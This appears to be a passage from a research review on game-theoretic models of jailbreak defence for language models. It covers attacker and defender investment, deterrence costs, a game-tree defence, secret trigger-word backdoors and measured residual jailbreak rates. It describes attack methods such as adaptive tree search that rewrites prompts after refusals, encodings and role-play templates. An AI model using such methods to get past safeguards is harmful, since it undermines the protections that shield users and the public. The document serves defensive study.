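| Discovery rate $m$ | Repair rate $\mu$ | Attacker's search rate $ra^*$ | Probability of compromise | Expected compromise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.43 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.1 | 0.43 | 0.054 |
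| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling either $m$ or $\mu$ lowers the probability of compromise from 0.6 to about 0.43. Faster repair (a higher $\mu$) lowers it by making a successful attack less valuable, so the attacker searches less. Faster repair also shortens any compromise that does occur, so doubling $\mu$ reduces expected compromise time more than doubling $m$ does.

Doubling the discovery rate makes the attacker search slightly harder. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports the same effect in an earlier Stackelberg model, adapted from Cold War work on weapons. The attacker in that model makes repeated independent attempts, each with the same chance of a breach. In an example where a breach is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker's best number of attempts is about 1.9 when that chance is 75%.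 As the chance falls, the number rises to a peak of 3.7 at 24%, then drops to zero below about 9.5%. A defender who saw attacks increase after strengthening a system might wrongly conclude that the money had been wasted.

Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching the point where no attacks occur the "Price of Deterrence". Majumdar and Chavan add the choice between finding weaknesses beforehand and repairing them afterwards.

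### When deterrence costs too much

A defender can often afford deterrence, but it may not be worth the cost. For example, suppose $\theta$ is 100, both rates start at 4, a compromise costs the defender $L = 1{,}000$ per unit of time, and raising either rate by 1 costs 10.

| Plan | $m$ | $\mu$ | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra spending | 4 | 4 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
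| Best plan if only discovery can improve | 6.25 | 4 | 22.5 | 125 | 147.5 |
| Deterrence through discovery alone | 25 | 4 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 10 | 10 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Best plan overall | 4 | 8.4 | 44 | 50 | 94 |

The cheapest plan leaves the attacker with a 42% chance of success. Deterrence would remove the remaining expected loss of 50 but would cost 76 more.

The reason is diminishing returns. With the repair rate fixed, one more unit of discovery reduces the expected loss by about

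$$\frac{L}{2\sqrt{\theta\mu m}}$$

which is 12.5 at the start and only 5 at the point of deterrence. At a price of 10 per unit, the defender should stop somewhere in between. In general, a defender who can improve only discovery should pay for full deterrence if a unit costs no more than $L/(2\theta)$. A larger loss for the defender or a higher search cost for the attacker raises that limit, and a more valuable exploit lowers it.

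When both kinds of investment are worthwhile but deterrence isn't, cheaper repair leaves the probability of compromise unchanged. The defender invests more in repair and less in discovery, keeping $m\mu$ constant, and each compromise ends sooner. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who could improve both discovery and repair rates had the same 58% chance of compromise as one who could improve only discovery, so a company that counted only successful jailbreaks would see no difference between them. However, the expected compromise time was 0.25 for the first defender and 0.58 for the second.

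These calculations suit an attack whose harm grows with time, such as one that keeps using a company's agent to steal data. They are a poor fit for a request for weapon instructions, because a repair can't take back an answer the model has already given. A high $\mu$ therefore neither reduces the harm nor deters the attacker. Only finding the weakness before the attack or delaying the attacker helps.

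Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers to illustrate the theory, and nobody has measured $v$, $m$ or $\mu$ for a released model. FAR.AI's prices give a rough idea of $c_A/r$, which resembles the cost of finding a jailbreak. They are $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5. If jailbreaks of the two models were equally valuable, $\theta$ would be at least 240 times lower for Fable 5, which would make deterrence much easier. This comparison applies only to attackers limited to FAR.AI's fixed attacks.

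### A game tree of prompts and replies

Majumdar and Chavan's defender makes one decision about budgets. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies the same kind of game to a single conversation. After an opening prompt, the defender commits to a reply in each round, and the attacker sees it before choosing the next prompt. The possible conversations form a tree. A branch that ends in a jailbreak scores +1 for the attacker and −1 for the defender, and any other ending scores zero for both.

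The defender needs to look ahead because a reply can be safe in itself and still help the attacker. If the model declines a request but offers a related safety tip, the attacker can build the next prompt on that tip. A defender who could see the whole tree would work backwards from the endings and choose replies that leave the attacker no winning branch.

A tree of every possible conversation is too large to search, so Han and Zhu explore part of it with a method from robot navigation. The method repeatedly picks a random new prompt, finds the most similar prompt already in the tree, and extends the tree from there towards the new one. Their defender, the Purple Agent, runs this search itself to anticipate attacks. It stores each prompt that led to a jailbreak, in the real conversation or in simulation, and blocks new prompts that are very close in meaning to any stored prompt.

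In 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two versions of the search found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. The simpler version found an average of 54.4 without it and 13.3 with it. The defence helped less on Llama 3.1 70B, where the stronger search found 33.8 jailbreaks in 100 rounds without it and 27.2 with it. Results varied a lot between the five runs of each test.

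Han and Zhu describe the defender's goal as a local equilibrium, in which the current prompt fails and nearby prompts have a low average success rate. Averaging over prompts can hide the few successful ones that an attacker needs. The experiments also didn't test harmless requests. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence is precise, but that number doesn't show how often the defence would block ordinary users.

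In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, the Purple Agent finds attacks by search and repairs a small family of weaknesses each time. Its repairs last because its memory only grows. After 200 rounds, it was still far from full coverage.

Which player moves first depends on the situation being modeled. In the game behind MAGIC, by Wen and colleagues, the attacker sends a prompt and the defender replies. This order matches a single exchange and suits min-max training. When a company sets its security budget, the defender moves first, because the company has to commit before it knows what attackers will do.

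### Do weaknesses stay discoverable?

Assuming a single minimum probability of discovery is hard to justify for real models. Secret trigger words, like those Qi's team built into GPT-3.5 Turbo, can reduce that probability to nearly zero. The probability also depends on the testing method. AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, while FAR.AI's fixed attacks later found none. OpenAI's repairs between the two tests may explain part of the difference, but the results still support using several methods of discovery.

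In Feng and colleagues' model, success probabilities go down to zero. If discovery works the same way, no positive $\epsilon$ applies to every attack. Under Majumdar and Chavan's assumption, with $\epsilon$ at 1%, cutting the expected number of surviving attacks to a tenth takes at most about 230 more rounds at any stage. In Feng and colleagues' model, with the exponent $\alpha$ at 0.4, the same reduction takes about 316 times as many attempts as the tester has already made. Testing would still find most weaknesses, but finding the last ones could take impractically long.

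Most queries to a released model are also harmless, so attacks are a small part of the traffic a developer can learn from. Developers can at least estimate the remaining risk. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance of failure on any one of up to 90,000 queries. Their better method was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't identify the prompt to repair.

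### Do repairs work?

Repairs against known attacks often work well, as the rapid response experiments and Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 showed. But a developer may never make the repair, as with the public jailbreak that still worked after DeepSeek's upgrade.

Evidence from newer models suggests that developers have defended against familiar disguises much better than against attacks that adapt. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Encodings, ciphers, role play and other fixed templates worked on Fable 5 in 0.04% of about 47,000 attempts. A tree search that rewrote its prompts after each refusal succeeded on 5.02% of the requests. This fits the mathematical model's distinction between families,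 since a search may still find another wording or encoding after developers patch one.

Checking a repair also takes many attempts. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that when a model answered each jailbreak prompt ten times, nearly one in five prompts produced responses with both the lowest and the highest possible harmfulness scores. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs to see it fail in 299 independent attempts in a row. Majumdar and Chavan therefore want any claim of a repair to state the failure rate it allows and the evidence for that rate.

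### Do earlier repairs last?

This is probably the weakest assumption. Later fine-tuning can undo refusals, even when the new data is harmless. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also warns that robustness measured in a model's default state may not hold in other states.

Majumdar and Chavan propose checking every update to an input filter against two growing lists, one of attacks it must block and one of harmless prompts it must allow. The second list rules out a filter that blocks everything. They built a small version that uses the proof checker Lean to verify updates against attacks from garak, an open-source testing tool. The check covers only the listed prompts, so protecting against a whole family of attacks would need a separate argument.

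A newer release isn't always harder to break. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran against both models succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against the later Fable 5.1. The success rate rose most, from 0.42% to 7.63%, for attacks that reworded a request once to make it more persuasive. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. That model wrote new prompts, so the results also don't show whether Fable 5.1 is vulnerable to any particular prompt that Fable 5 resisted.

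Replacing the underlying model could undo more of the work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared small models from repeated pretraining runs on the same data. All the models received the same safety training, except that the order of the examples varied. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

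Models from different pretraining runs still shared some weaknesses. A prompt that broke one model at least 90% of the time did the same to a model from another run in 60.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for models from the same run. The largest models had a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in commercial systems. Still, a developer who pretrains a new model should expect weaknesses that testing the old one didn't reveal. Repairs to a separate classifier that reads only text can carry over to the new model, but a probe that reads the main model's internal activity would need retraining.
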